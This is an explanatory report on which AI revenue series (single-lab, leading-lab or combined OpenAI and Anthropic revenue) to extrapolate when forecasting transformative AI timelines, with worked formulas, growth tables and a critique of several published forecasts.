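# Which AI revenue series to extrapolate when forecasting AI timelines

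## How a revenue trend is turned into a date

Revenue extrapolation is a way of forecasting when AI will become transformative, meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecaster takes AI companies' past revenue, assumes that it will keep growing at its recent pace, and finds the year in which it would reach a sum that only very capable AI could earn. Forecasters like the method partly because revenue is hard to dispute as evidence that customers find the models worth paying for, whatever one thinks of benchmarks. Customers now pay OpenAI and Anthropic a combined total of almost ten billion dollars a month for their models, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

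"AI revenue" can mean one company's sales, the combined sales of several companies, or spending anywhere along the supply chain from chip factories to office software. These quantities differ in size and in how fast they grow, and the differences in growth matter much more for the forecast.

### The calculation

A forecaster first picks a revenue series, which is a set of revenue figures over time with a fixed rule for what goes in. The series has a current level R, in dollars a year, and a growth factor g, the number by which it multiplies in a year (a series growing at 3x triples). The forecaster then picks a threshold T, the revenue at which transformative AI must already exist. If growth stays constant, revenue after t years is R × g^t. Setting that equal to T and solving for t gives

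t = ln(T/R) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. That is the whole method.

Measuring g takes two points on the series. If revenue goes from R₁ to R₂ over d years, then g = (R₂/R₁)^(1/d). You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion a year in August. That is a 3.5-fold rise in about seven and a half months, or 7.5x a year. The companies' combined revenue grew 3.1x over 2024 and 4.7x over 2025, so g depends heavily on the period the forecaster measures. Choosing g also involves a judgment about the future. In their own calculation, You and Bye use 3x, well below the latest pace, and find that about $100 billion a year would grow to the size of the world economy in about six years. They say this is done "very naively" and do not offer it as a reasonable forecast.

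From here on, this report uses three fixed thresholds, $1 trillion, $10 trillion and $100 trillion a year, and leaves aside the separate dispute over where the threshold should be. The largest is close to gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries, which is somewhat over $100 trillion a year.

A fixed dollar threshold is not adjusted for inflation, and neither is Epoch AI's *AI Companies*, the public dataset from which many of these forecasts start. This has little effect on the forecast date. If revenue triples every year and inflation is 3%, raising a threshold of 1,000 times current revenue in line with prices delays the date by about two months.

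### The AI Futures Project's example

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the calculation in a few lines of a much longer post. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) took its inputs from Epoch's data: frontier AI companies were earning something like $20 billion a year, and the figure was growing around 4.1x a year. For a threshold the group used $100 trillion. The ratio T/R is then 5,000, and

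t = ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 8.52 / 1.41 ≈ 6.0 years

which lands around the end of 2031.

The group conceded that there is "something silly" about extrapolating revenue, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. But it argued that AI could be an exception because AI can in principle do everything, and that the method provides at least some evidence now that AI is a major industry. So the group gave revenue some weight in its overall view. It did not give revenue more weight, partly because revenue trends change all the time and the group wanted to predict what drives those changes instead of assuming there would be none. The other reason was that it is unclear what level of revenue would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. The group's main model therefore extrapolated measured AI capabilities.

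Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, viewed the method a little more favorably. He thought the point at which AI revenue makes up most of the world economy was a decent proxy for the arrival of AGI, but he trusted the method less than the group's model. He summarized its answer as "Early 2030s." He also said in advance that revenue growth of 4x or more during 2026 would be evidence for an earlier date, and growth of 2x or less would be evidence for a later one. According to You and Bye's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had already grown 3.5x by August, with four months of the year left.

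That same month, the group made revenue a formal part of its forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading lab would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used three separate measures: the length of coding task that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers at the labs, and revenue. They gave the speedup the most weight because it is clearer what speedup an Automated Coder would imply than what revenue it would imply.

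In this version, the AI Futures Project ties revenue to AI capability instead of directly to time. It fits the leading lab's revenue to a capability score and finds that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. A slowdown in data-center building can therefore slow revenue growth in the model, which the simple formula cannot represent. But the forecasters still had to choose a current growth rate. They chose 5x to 7x a year, although Anthropic, the leading lab, had been growing at 10x, because they expected its growth to slow soon. In the simple formula, using the lower rate delays a thousandfold rise in revenue by between half a year and 1.3 years.

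### The candidate series

The December 2025 example covered frontier AI companies in general, and the August 2026 one covered a single company. Neither is the only reasonable choice.

A leader series tracks the revenue of whichever lab earns most at each date. A combined series adds up the revenue of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In practice, these are often OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud AI revenue is what providers such as Microsoft and Amazon earn from renting out AI computing power and selling AI services. Further up the supply chain, a forecaster can extrapolate the sales of chip makers such as Nvidia, or capital expenditure, which is company spending on long-lived assets such as data centers. End-customer revenue is what final buyers pay for AI anywhere in the chain, excluding sales between AI suppliers. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research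 outlet Exponential View that puts end-customer revenue for the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion a year as of June 2026.

These series overlap. Part of what a customer pays a lab goes to a cloud provider and from there to a chip maker, so adding the series together counts some dollars more than once.

### Errors of level and errors of slope

Suppose a series overstates revenue by a constant factor k. A forecaster who starts from kR instead of R gets a date that is too early by

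ln(k) / ln(g)

years. For a series that counts every dollar twice, this comes to 1.0 year at 2x growth, 0.63 years at 3x and 0.30 years at 10x. The threshold has dropped out of the expression. The error is the same whether the forecaster is aiming at $1 trillion or $100 trillion, and the faster the series grows, the less the error matters.

The growth factor behaves differently. It sits in the denominator, so an error in it stretches or shrinks the entire wait.

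| Growth factor | Years to rise tenfold | Years to rise a hundredfold | Years to rise a thousandfold | Shift from counting every dollar twice (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 4x | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 10x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 would have to grow about a thousandfold to reach $100 trillion. If revenue grows 3x a year but a forecaster assumes 4x, the forecast date for reaching $100 trillion will be 1.3 years too early. With the correct growth rate, the forecaster would have to overstate the starting revenue about fourfold to make the same error.

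The December 2025 example shows both effects. Its starting level of $20 billion was too low, since You and Bye's later figures put OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $30 billion at the turn of the year. Correcting this multiplies R by 1.5 and moves the date about three and a half months earlier, from the end of 2031 to the autumn of that year. Keeping the corrected level but replacing the 4.1x growth rate with You and Bye's more cautious 3x moves the date to the spring of 2033, more than a year and a half later. The 50% correction to the starting level therefore changes the date less than a disagreement over the growth rate that both sides would probably consider modest.

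An overcount therefore distorts the forecast date mainly when it changes relative to true revenue. A series can be far too large or too small and still give a usable date if its growth rate is about right. Suppose a series overstates true revenue by 20% at the start of a year and by 50% at the end. If true revenue tripled, the series shows growth of 3 × 1.5/1.2, or 3.75x. Extending that curve assumes that the ratio of reported to true revenue will keep growing by a quarter every year, and the thousandfold rise then takes 5.2 years instead of 6.3. The same arithmetic applies to suppliers whose sales grow faster than final demand, and to a company that is taking customers from its rivals, since its growth is the industry's growth multiplied by the growth of its own share.

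These calculations assume that g is constant, which is the weakest part of the method. You and Bye write that companies this size would ordinarily be expected to slow from 3x annual growth to 2x, then to 50% a year, then to the 20–30% of a mature technology giant. Suppose each of the first three rates lasts one year, starting from $105 billion in August 2026, and growth then settles at 25%. Revenue still passes $1 trillion near the end of 2029, a little over a year later than at a steady 3x, but it passes $100 trillion around 2050 instead of late 2032. A forecast for the lowest threshold can therefore stay roughly right through a fairly ordinary slowdown, while a forecast for the highest depends almost entirely on no such slowdown happening.

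### Run rate and trailing revenue

A forecaster who has chosen a company and a growth rate still has two common ways to state current revenue. Trailing revenue is what the company booked over the past twelve months. The run rate, or annualized revenue, is revenue from a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a year. The two are equal when sales are flat, but for an AI lab they can differ by a factor of two or more because the trailing figure includes months when the company was much smaller.

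Under steady growth the gap has an exact size. Let the current run rate be R. The rate s years ago was R × g^(−s), and adding this up over the past year gives trailing revenue of R × (1 − 1/g) / ln(g). The ratio of run rate to trailing revenue is therefore

ln(g) / (1 − 1/g)

which is 1.39 at 2x growth, 1.65 at 3x, 1.85 at 4x and 2.56 at 10x.

As long as growth is steady, the ratio between the run rate and trailing revenue is constant, so the discrepancy is an error of level. The expression for a constant overcount gives a shift of 0.47 years at 2x annual growth, 0.45 at 3x and 0.41 at 10x. A forecast from trailing revenue therefore runs a little under six months behind one from the run rate, almost regardless of how fast the company is growing. This is because a year's revenue describes the middle of that year, which was six months ago. Dating each figure at the midpoint of the period it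 covers removes nearly all of the difference, leaving about two weeks at 3x and about a month at 10x.

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic booked $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $67.8 billion when multiplied by four. The run rate Anthropic reported for October 31 was about $81 billion. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. The midpoint of the quarter is in mid-August, and the midpoint of the 28 days is in mid-October. Two months of growth at around 3x a year is enough to account for the whole gap, so the two figures are compatible.

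Trailing twelve-month revenue is lower still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the nine months to the end of September. That leaves out the last quarter of 2025, when revenue was presumably between the $1.4 billion of the quarter before and the roughly $4.7 billion of the quarter after. The twelve-month total is therefore between $35 billion and $38 billion. Ehsan calculates a run rate of about $71 billion for the same date, around twice as much. Quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, for which the formula predicts a ratio of 2.7. The actual ratio is lower because growth was uneven, fastest in the first half of 2026 and slower by the third quarter.

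A run rate is based on so few days of revenue that one strong month can raise it quickly. Ehsan notes that Anthropic's figure can also swing with holiday usage and can include charges to customers whom the company later finds in breach of its usage policies. But a run rate is more current than a twelve-month total, which is already out of date when it is published if revenue is growing severalfold a year.

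Either measure works if the forecaster uses it throughout. Mixing them distorts the growth rate, and public data makes this easy to do. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes the fields of Epoch's dataset, in which one column holds revenue on an annual basis whatever the original report measured. Some entries are run rates, some are quarters scaled up to a year, and some are full calendar years, such as OpenAI's $28 million for 2022. A separate column records which is which, and a forecaster who overlooks it can misjudge growth badly. If a company is growing at 3x a year, and the first point of its series is trailing revenue while the second, a year later, is a run rate, the apparent growth factor is 3 × 1.65, or 4.9x. The projected time for a thousandfold rise then falls from 6.3 years to 4.3. With the two points three years apart, the apparent factor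 is about 3.5x a year, which still shortens the projection by ten months. Young companies are the most exposed to this error, because their records are short and their early figures are often whatever a journalist managed to obtain.

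## Extrapolating a single company

Forecasters reach their earliest dates by extending the curve of a single fast-growing lab. In early 2026 Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop, did this with Anthropic. The argument fits in three lines:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown 10x a year for three years and stood at about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025. It may keep growing at that rate.
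2. The leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
3. AGI therefore arrives between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

Larsen defined AGI as the point at which losing the AIs would slow AI research more than losing the human researchers would. Larsen trusted the second premise more than almost any other way of dating AGI, because revenue reflects what AI does in the real world, while it is very hard to say which benchmark score amounts to AGI. The first premise seemed more doubtful to Larsen, who expected growth to slow at some point but could not say when, and could imagine the trend continuing until AGI.

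Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was closer to $9 billion, but starting from that figure delays every date by only about two and a half weeks. The high growth factor also makes the answer look more precise than the second premise is. A company growing 10x a year crosses the hundredfold range from $100 billion to $10 trillion in two years, but one growing 3.4x a year, roughly OpenAI's pace, takes 3.8 years.

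### Can tenfold growth last?

Computing power is one reason to doubt the extrapolation. Anthropic can raise its revenue by using more computing power to serve customers or by earning more per unit of it. It grew partly by shifting computing power from research to customers, but that cannot continue once most of it serves customers. A reader of Larsen's argument expected Anthropic's total computing power to only about triple in 2027, and again in 2028. For revenue to grow tenfold a year, revenue per unit of computing power would then have to be 3.3 times as high after one year and 11 times as high after two.

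Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and the reader who had raised the objection admitted to being surprised. But the constraint was always going to tighten later, and the company's accounts show signs of it. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% in the second quarter of 2026 to 15% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so revenue per dollar of adjusted cost fell by about 5%. Anthropic was buying expensive computing power on short contracts, and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the two quarters. Cost in dollars is only a rough proxy for units of computing power, but Larsen's curve needs revenue per unit to more than triple every year, and nothing in the third quarter suggests that this is happening.

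Larsen also accepted that one lab's growth could fall back toward the industry's. This is a serious worry because the two labs' curves diverge so far when extended. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $21 billion a year at the end of 2025. At 3.4x a year, it would reach about $830 billion by the end of 2028. Larsen's curve puts Anthropic at $10 trillion by then, twelve times as much. Long before that, OpenAI could probably make more money by renting its computers to Anthropic than by running its own models on them.

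Defenders of the curve reply that if Anthropic had been catching up, its growth should have faded as it neared OpenAI's size. Instead, it grew ninefold in 2025 and then sped up. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year, according to You and Bye. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Zoom and Moderna did at least double their sales within a quarter from run rates above $1 billion, but their growth collapsed soon afterward. Anthropic's growth was not driven by a pandemic, which is some reason to expect it to last longer, but the two cases show that forecasters may get little warning of a slowdown.

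The size of the world economy also limits how long a single company's revenue can keep growing at its current rate. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in April 2026, or 300-fold in three years. If it rose 300-fold in each of the next two three-year periods, it would reach $2,700 trillion in 2032. The world economy would have to grow by about 70% a year to equal the company's sales. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that cautious people should put more weight on benchmark and revenue trends than on the expert forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected. Yarrow Bouchard replied in the comments that the revenue growth so far is compatible with several explanations.

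I think a forecast can stop before the curve gets that far. Larsen's stops at $10 trillion, less than a tenth of gross world product. Tenfold growth from 2025 must end by about 2030, but the arithmetic gives no reason for it to end before revenue reaches $1 trillion. A forecaster who uses the $100 trillion threshold, however, is assuming that a single company's sales will match the output of the entire world by the end of 2029.

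Critics also call the argument circular because, if Anthropic can reach $10 trillion only by building AGI, any evidence that it will reach $10 trillion must already be evidence that it will build AGI. Defenders reply that revenue growth measures how fast AI is becoming useful, which is evidence about the pace of progress whatever the end point is called.

### OpenAI's slower curve

The same calculation gives dates one to two years later for OpenAI than for Anthropic, even though OpenAI began 2026 with more than twice Anthropic's revenue. Growing 3.4x a year from $21 billion, OpenAI reaches $1 trillion in early 2029 and $10 trillion in January 2031. Anthropic, growing 10x a year from $9 billion, reaches those levels in early 2028 and early 2029.

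The 3.4x figure comes from Epoch AI, which fitted a single exponential curve to OpenAI's revenue from the time it first reached $1 billion a year. The curve accounts for 99% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.99), but the figure depends on where the series starts. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI compared two models of OpenAI's revenue between March 2023 and August 2025, one with a constant growth rate and one with a growth rate that changes once. Adding a second rate always brings the curve closer to the data, so Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for every extra parameter.

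A model with a break in the growth rate fit OpenAI's revenue better than one without. Revenue grew 13.8x a year until the end of 2023 (90% interval 9.5x to 20x) and 3.2x a year after that (3.0x to 3.4x). A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from December 2023, when revenue was $2 billion a year, would have expected it to pass $1 trillion a year in May 2026. Actual revenue by then was somewhere between $25 billion and $40 billion a year. There is no obvious rule for predicting when such a break will come, since OpenAI's growth slowed at $2 billion a year but Anthropic was still growing about tenfold a year when it passed that size.

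*AI 2027* used even less data. Its forecast of computing power assumed that AI companies would roughly triple their revenue each year. It based this on two data points about OpenAI, $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and expected the trend to slow gradually. A reader asked whether there was more data, since a straight line fits any two points. There was a little more. For 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI had found one annual total and seven monthly figures for OpenAI, and four monthly figures for Anthropic.

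Tripling turned out to be a good guess for OpenAI, whose run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye. But it was a poor guess for Anthropic, which was ahead by then.

### The crossover forecast

In February 2026, Epoch AI extended both companies' revenue curves to see where they would meet. This is a useful test of single-company extrapolation because the forecast was specific and its outcome was known within months.

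Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue was growing 10x a year (90% interval 8x to 12x) and OpenAI's 3.4x (3.3x to 3.6x). The extrapolated curves crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion a year, with an interval from February 2026 to April 2027. These intervals reflect only the noise in the data, not the chance that the trends themselves would change, and in its newsletter Epoch AI called extrapolating recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues". According to press reports that Epoch cited, both companies were budgeting for slower growth in 2026, about 2.2x for OpenAI and 4x or less for Anthropic.

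Anthropic's run rate probably passed OpenAI's around the end of March, four or five months before Epoch's central date but within its interval. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, collected Anthropic's statements of its run rate: $14 billion on February 12, more than $30 billion on April 6, and more than $47 billion in May. You and Bye put the two labs' combined run rate at around $55 billion at the end of March, which leaves about $25 billion for OpenAI.

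By August, Anthropic's run rate was clearly higher than OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gave Anthropic's run rate at the end of July as $65 billion, citing Bloomberg, and OpenAI's as $40 billion, citing an internal message from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Both Axios and Fortune (2026) warned that the companies may calculate their figures differently. The two companies do book sales through cloud providers differently, which raises Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's, so under the same accounting Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI somewhat later.

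Epoch's curve for OpenAI was nearly right, at $43 billion against an actual figure of just over $40 billion. Almost all of the error was in the curve for Anthropic, which was far too low. Epoch had found some evidence that Anthropic was slowing down. A version of the fit with a break in July 2025, and growth of 7x a year afterward, did better on the statistical test, with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. But it moved the expected crossing to December 2026, which was further off than the simple curve's estimate, so flattening a steep curve does not always improve the forecast. The companies' internal forecasts missed by even more. A test of this kind can detect a slowdown that has already happened, but it cannot predict that a new generation of coding agents will sell extremely well.

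### Both labs slow down

Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed. Its revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Nolan reports that quarterly growth dropped from about 144% to about 47%. A year of growth at the first rate would multiply a company's revenue by 35, compared with 4.7 at the second.

The run rate suggests an even sharper slowdown. It rose from $65 billion at the end of July to about $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of only 2.4x a year. I would not rely too heavily on this figure, since the July number came from a press report and the October one from the company. But the quarterly comparison is somewhat out of date, because it measures growth between mid-May and mid-August, when Anthropic was still benefiting from its spring surge.

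Anthropic was still ahead of Larsen's curve. Growth of tenfold a year from $9 billion would have brought it to about $61 billion by the end of October, $20 billion less than it was earning. To reach $100 billion by the end of the year, it needed to grow 23% in two months, or about 3.5x a year. The first date in Larsen's argument may therefore turn out almost exactly right.

The later date is much more doubtful, because it depends on future growth. Larsen's curve had Anthropic reaching $10 trillion at the end of 2028. Starting from $81 billion, Anthropic would reach it at the end of 2029 if it grew 4.7x a year, or in the spring of 2032 if it grew 2.4x a year. In the spring, one critic of revenue extrapolation offered to bet that Anthropic would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026. Reaching it would now take 54% growth in two months, so the critic would probably win.

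A single company's revenue can also depend heavily on a few customers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's five largest accounts brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much in total. Much of the growth has therefore come from existing customers using far more AI. They can keep expanding for a while, but no company's AI budget can grow ninefold every year for long, and losing a large customer to a rival would visibly lower the revenue curve.

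OpenAI's growth seems to have stopped for two months. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as at the end of September and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The same figures appear in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) and, in Chinese, in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026). All three articles are based on one *Wall Street Journal* story, which relied on anonymous sources.

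The September figure has some separate support. 杨 writes that OpenAI said on a call that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of that month. Bloomberg had also reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. That is equivalent to $40 billion a year, which matches the run rate Brockman gave in the middle of that quarter. The only support for the November figure is the *Journal*'s sources.

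OpenAI did not dispute the number in its response. It told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its run rate from enterprise customers had doubled in the third quarter. But that quarter ended in September, before the two flat months began. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates annualized revenue. Landymore describes it as revenue from active subscriptions plus a projection of a year's usage based on recent data, so a weak month of usage could hold down the whole figure.

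The *Journal*'s sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. If they are right, the pause is evidence about one product and much less about demand for AI. It also shows that growth measured over a short window can be a poor basis for extrapolation. OpenAI's third-quarter growth extrapolates to 5x a year, but the next two months give a growth factor of 1, for which the formula gives no date because the logarithm of 1 is zero. From August 2025 to November 2026, OpenAI grew at about 2.7x a year. Using that rate instead of 3.4x, from the same $50 billion, delays its arrival at $1 trillion by about six months.

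### Following whichever lab is ahead

The leader series consists of OpenAI's revenue until the spring of 2026 and Anthropic's after that, so a forecaster who uses it does not have to choose one company. The argument for it is that transformative AI will presumably appear first at a leading lab, so the leader's revenue should be a better guide to the frontier than the revenue of a lab that has fallen behind.

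This is the series behind the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. The group counted only companies that develop AI models, which excludes Nvidia, although Nvidia earns more from AI than any lab does. The capability score in its fit is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. If E is the leading model's score, and the leading lab earns R₀ when the score is E₀, then

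R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

The group put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, which makes revenue grow 10x a year.

A revenue forecast based on capability instead of time changes with the pace of progress. If a shortage of data centers cut progress to 7.5 points a year, revenue growth in the formula would drop to 3.2x a year. If AI took over more of the research and progress doubled to 30 points a year, revenue would grow 100x a year. The forecasters also used the formula to turn a guess about revenue into a guess about capability. They chose the revenue at which they expected an Automated Coder, found the corresponding score, and used the rest of their model to estimate when AI would reach it.

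They did not fully trust the fit. It leaves out how much of its computing power a lab devotes to customers and how much profit it makes on that service, both of which have affected revenue. Even with those held constant, revenue might not rise exponentially with capability. They tried to allow for this by using a lower growth rate of 5x to 7x a year. With the index rising 15 points a year, that rate means a tenfold increase in revenue now takes 18 to 21 points.

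One reader of the AI Futures Project's post also pointed out that a lab can sell more AI without coming much closer to AI that works without human programmers, in which case revenue grows faster than capability. Another thought that competition between labs of similar quality could hold revenue down however capable the models became. Anthropic's price cuts are slight evidence for the second view. Both effects are hard to estimate, and they would bias the group's forecast in opposite directions, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

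Revenue has less than half the weight in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast. According to a reader who quoted the group's website, the method based on how much AI speeds up programmers has a weight of 49.9%, and revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete share the rest. So far the exact weights have made little difference, because all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this encouraging because he had guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would produce. The group acknowledged, though, that it might have favored its existing views without noticing.

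The leader series still has a problem, because it can grow when one lab overtakes another even if the industry doesn't grow. In an industry with two labs and constant total sales of $100 billion, one lab's sales might fall from $60 billion to $50 billion and then to $20 billion, while the other's rise from $40 billion to $50 billion and then to $80 billion. The leader series would go from $60 billion to $50 billion to $80 billion. It would shrink at first because the leader was losing customers, then grow by 60% as the second lab took the lead.

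The real figures have the same pattern on top of rapid growth. The table shows approximate run rates in billions of dollars. The OpenAI figures for the ends of 2024, 2025 and March 2026 are You and Bye's combined totals minus Anthropic's revenue.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Leader series |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| End of 2024 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| End of 2025 | 21 | 9 | 21 |
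| End of March 2026 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| End of July 2026 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| End of October 2026 | 50 | 81 | 81 |

During 2025, while OpenAI was ahead, the leader series grew 3.8x and the two labs' combined revenue grew more than 4.5x. From the end of March to the end of October 2026, with Anthropic ahead, the leader series grew at about 5.5x a year and combined revenue at about 4.4x. The reversal happened because the leader series had switched from a company that was losing market share to one that was gaining it, not because of anything in the industry as a whole.

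Forecasters can make a larger mistake by extrapolating from the past revenue of today's leader alone. Anthropic's revenue grew about 10.6x a year between the end of 2023 and October 2026, but for most of that time Anthropic was a distant second. The revenue of whichever lab was ahead at the time grew only about 3.7x a year. Anthropic's growth looks so steep partly because a forecaster in late 2026 already knows which of the smaller labs won. Starting from $81 billion, revenue would reach $10 trillion in November 2028 if it grew 10.6x a year, and in the middle of 2030 if it grew 3.7x. The AI Futures Project's 5x to 7x gives dates between the spring and autumn of 2029.

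## Adding up the labs and separating out market share

A lab's revenue grows when customers spend more on AI, and also when they move their spending to it from a rival. If C is the labs' combined revenue and s is one lab's share of it, the lab's revenue is s × C, so over any period

lab's growth factor = combined growth factor × growth factor of the lab's share

During 2025, Anthropic's revenue grew 9x, from $1 billion to $9 billion a year. Combined revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI grew 4.6x, from $6.5 billion to $30 billion. Anthropic's 9x growth is the product of the 4.6x combined growth and a doubling of its share, from 15% to 30%. OpenAI's revenue grew only 3.8x because its share fell from 85% to 70%.

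Anthropic's share of combined revenue can rise from 30% to at most 100%, a factor of 3.3. At 2025's growth rate, combined revenue grows by that factor in about 0.8 years. A forecaster who expects Anthropic to take the entire market should therefore expect it to reach any given revenue level about 0.8 years earlier than if its share stayed at 30%. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 9x a year while combined revenue grew 4.6x, its share would double every year and pass 100% in the autumn of 2027.

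The same calculation works for other periods, using the approximate run rates from the previous section.

| Period | Anthropic's growth | Combined growth | Growth of Anthropic's share | Share at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10x | 3.1x | 3.2x | 15% |
| 2025 | 9x | 4.6x | 2.0x | 30% |
| January to July 2026 | 7.2x | 3.5x | 2.1x | 62% |
| August to October 2026 | 1.25x | 1.25x | 1.0x | 62% |

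About half of Anthropic's revenue growth in 2024 came from gaining market share and the rest from growth of the industry as a whole, if growth is measured in logarithms so that the two parts add up. The industry therefore grew more slowly than Anthropic's well-known tenfold pace.

Anthropic's share has also risen in bursts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) reports that OpenAI's revenue went from $5 billion to $13 billion in the first part of 2025 and Anthropic's from $1 billion to $5 billion, and puts Anthropic's share at 28% by August. That share gained only two more points by December, then passed half in about a month in early 2026. According to Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, Anthropic's revenue rose from $19 billion in early March to above $30 billion in early April, while OpenAI's was above $25 billion at the end of February.

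Anthropic's share of the two labs' combined revenue has been flat since July, and booked revenue supports this. Third-quarter sales were $10 billion at OpenAI, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and about $17 billion at Anthropic. Both had grown by nearly half since the second quarter, so Anthropic had 63% of the total in each quarter. About half of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth after July came from its share no longer rising, and the other half from slower combined growth. Even if Anthropic took all of OpenAI's business, its revenue would grow only by about as much as it would in four months at the labs' combined 2025 growth rate.

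### Epoch AI's combined series

In their August 2026 analysis, You and Bye combined the two labs' revenue so that the growth rate would not include the effect of Anthropic catching up with a larger rival and then overtaking it.

| Date | Combined revenue (billions of dollars a year) | Annual growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7x |
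| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5x |

Dividing $30 billion by $6.5 billion gives 4.6 and not 4.7, presumably because the two data points are not exactly a year apart.

Companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, but growth sped up each year even as the labs got bigger, and You and Bye considered two explanations. One is that the latest jump is temporary. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, became good enough to sell widely around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had caused a similar jump, taking OpenAI's revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to $1 billion, after which its growth fell to about 3x. On this view, revenue follows a series of S-curves, each of which levels off, and it is unclear how many more are to come. The other explanation is that AI is on its way to automating the whole economy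 and will not level off as earlier technologies did.

Which is right depends partly on whether revenue has grown because the models improved or because more people adopted them. Adoption slows after a few years, but revenue can keep growing for as long as the models improve. The combined series doesn't show how much each contributed. You and Bye expect that if benchmark scores keep rising and revenue passes $300 billion in the next year, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving in August 2027. If they are right, revenue could reach the lowest of the three thresholds through adoption alone.

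If the labs' combined revenue keeps growing 3x a year, as in You and Bye's naive extrapolation, the leading labs would match the largest technology companies within one to two years. In less than four years, their revenue would equal the amount by which the world economy grows in a year, and in about six it would equal the size of the world economy. You and Bye conclude that either growth slows within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy, but they don't say which they expect.

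They also gave several caveats. The labs account for revenue differently, and the series leaves out the rest of the frontier AI market, although OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of it. Growth may also have already been slowing within 2026. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the three months to the end of March, reaching around $55 billion, but then took about four months to double again. You and Bye warned against taking these intervals literally, because the dates and amounts are uncertain.

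The later figures make the slowdown much clearer. Combined revenue grew at about 11x a year in the first quarter and about 7x a year over the next four months. By the end of October it was about $131 billion, a pace of only 2.4x a year since the end of July. Single months are noisy, though. Ehsan reports that Anthropic's run rate jumped by about $10 billion in October alone, but also that the company warns investors in its filing of a possible sharp slowdown.

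Two common ways of measuring growth would hide most of this slowdown. Quarterly totals lag behind the run rate, so booked revenue at the two labs still rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters, or 4.6x a year. Growth over the calendar year would also look strong. Combined revenue needs to reach only $141 billion by the end of December to match 2025's 4.7x, and it was already within 8% of that at the end of October. So 2026 could easily look as strong as 2025, even though growth was much slower at the end of the year than at the start.

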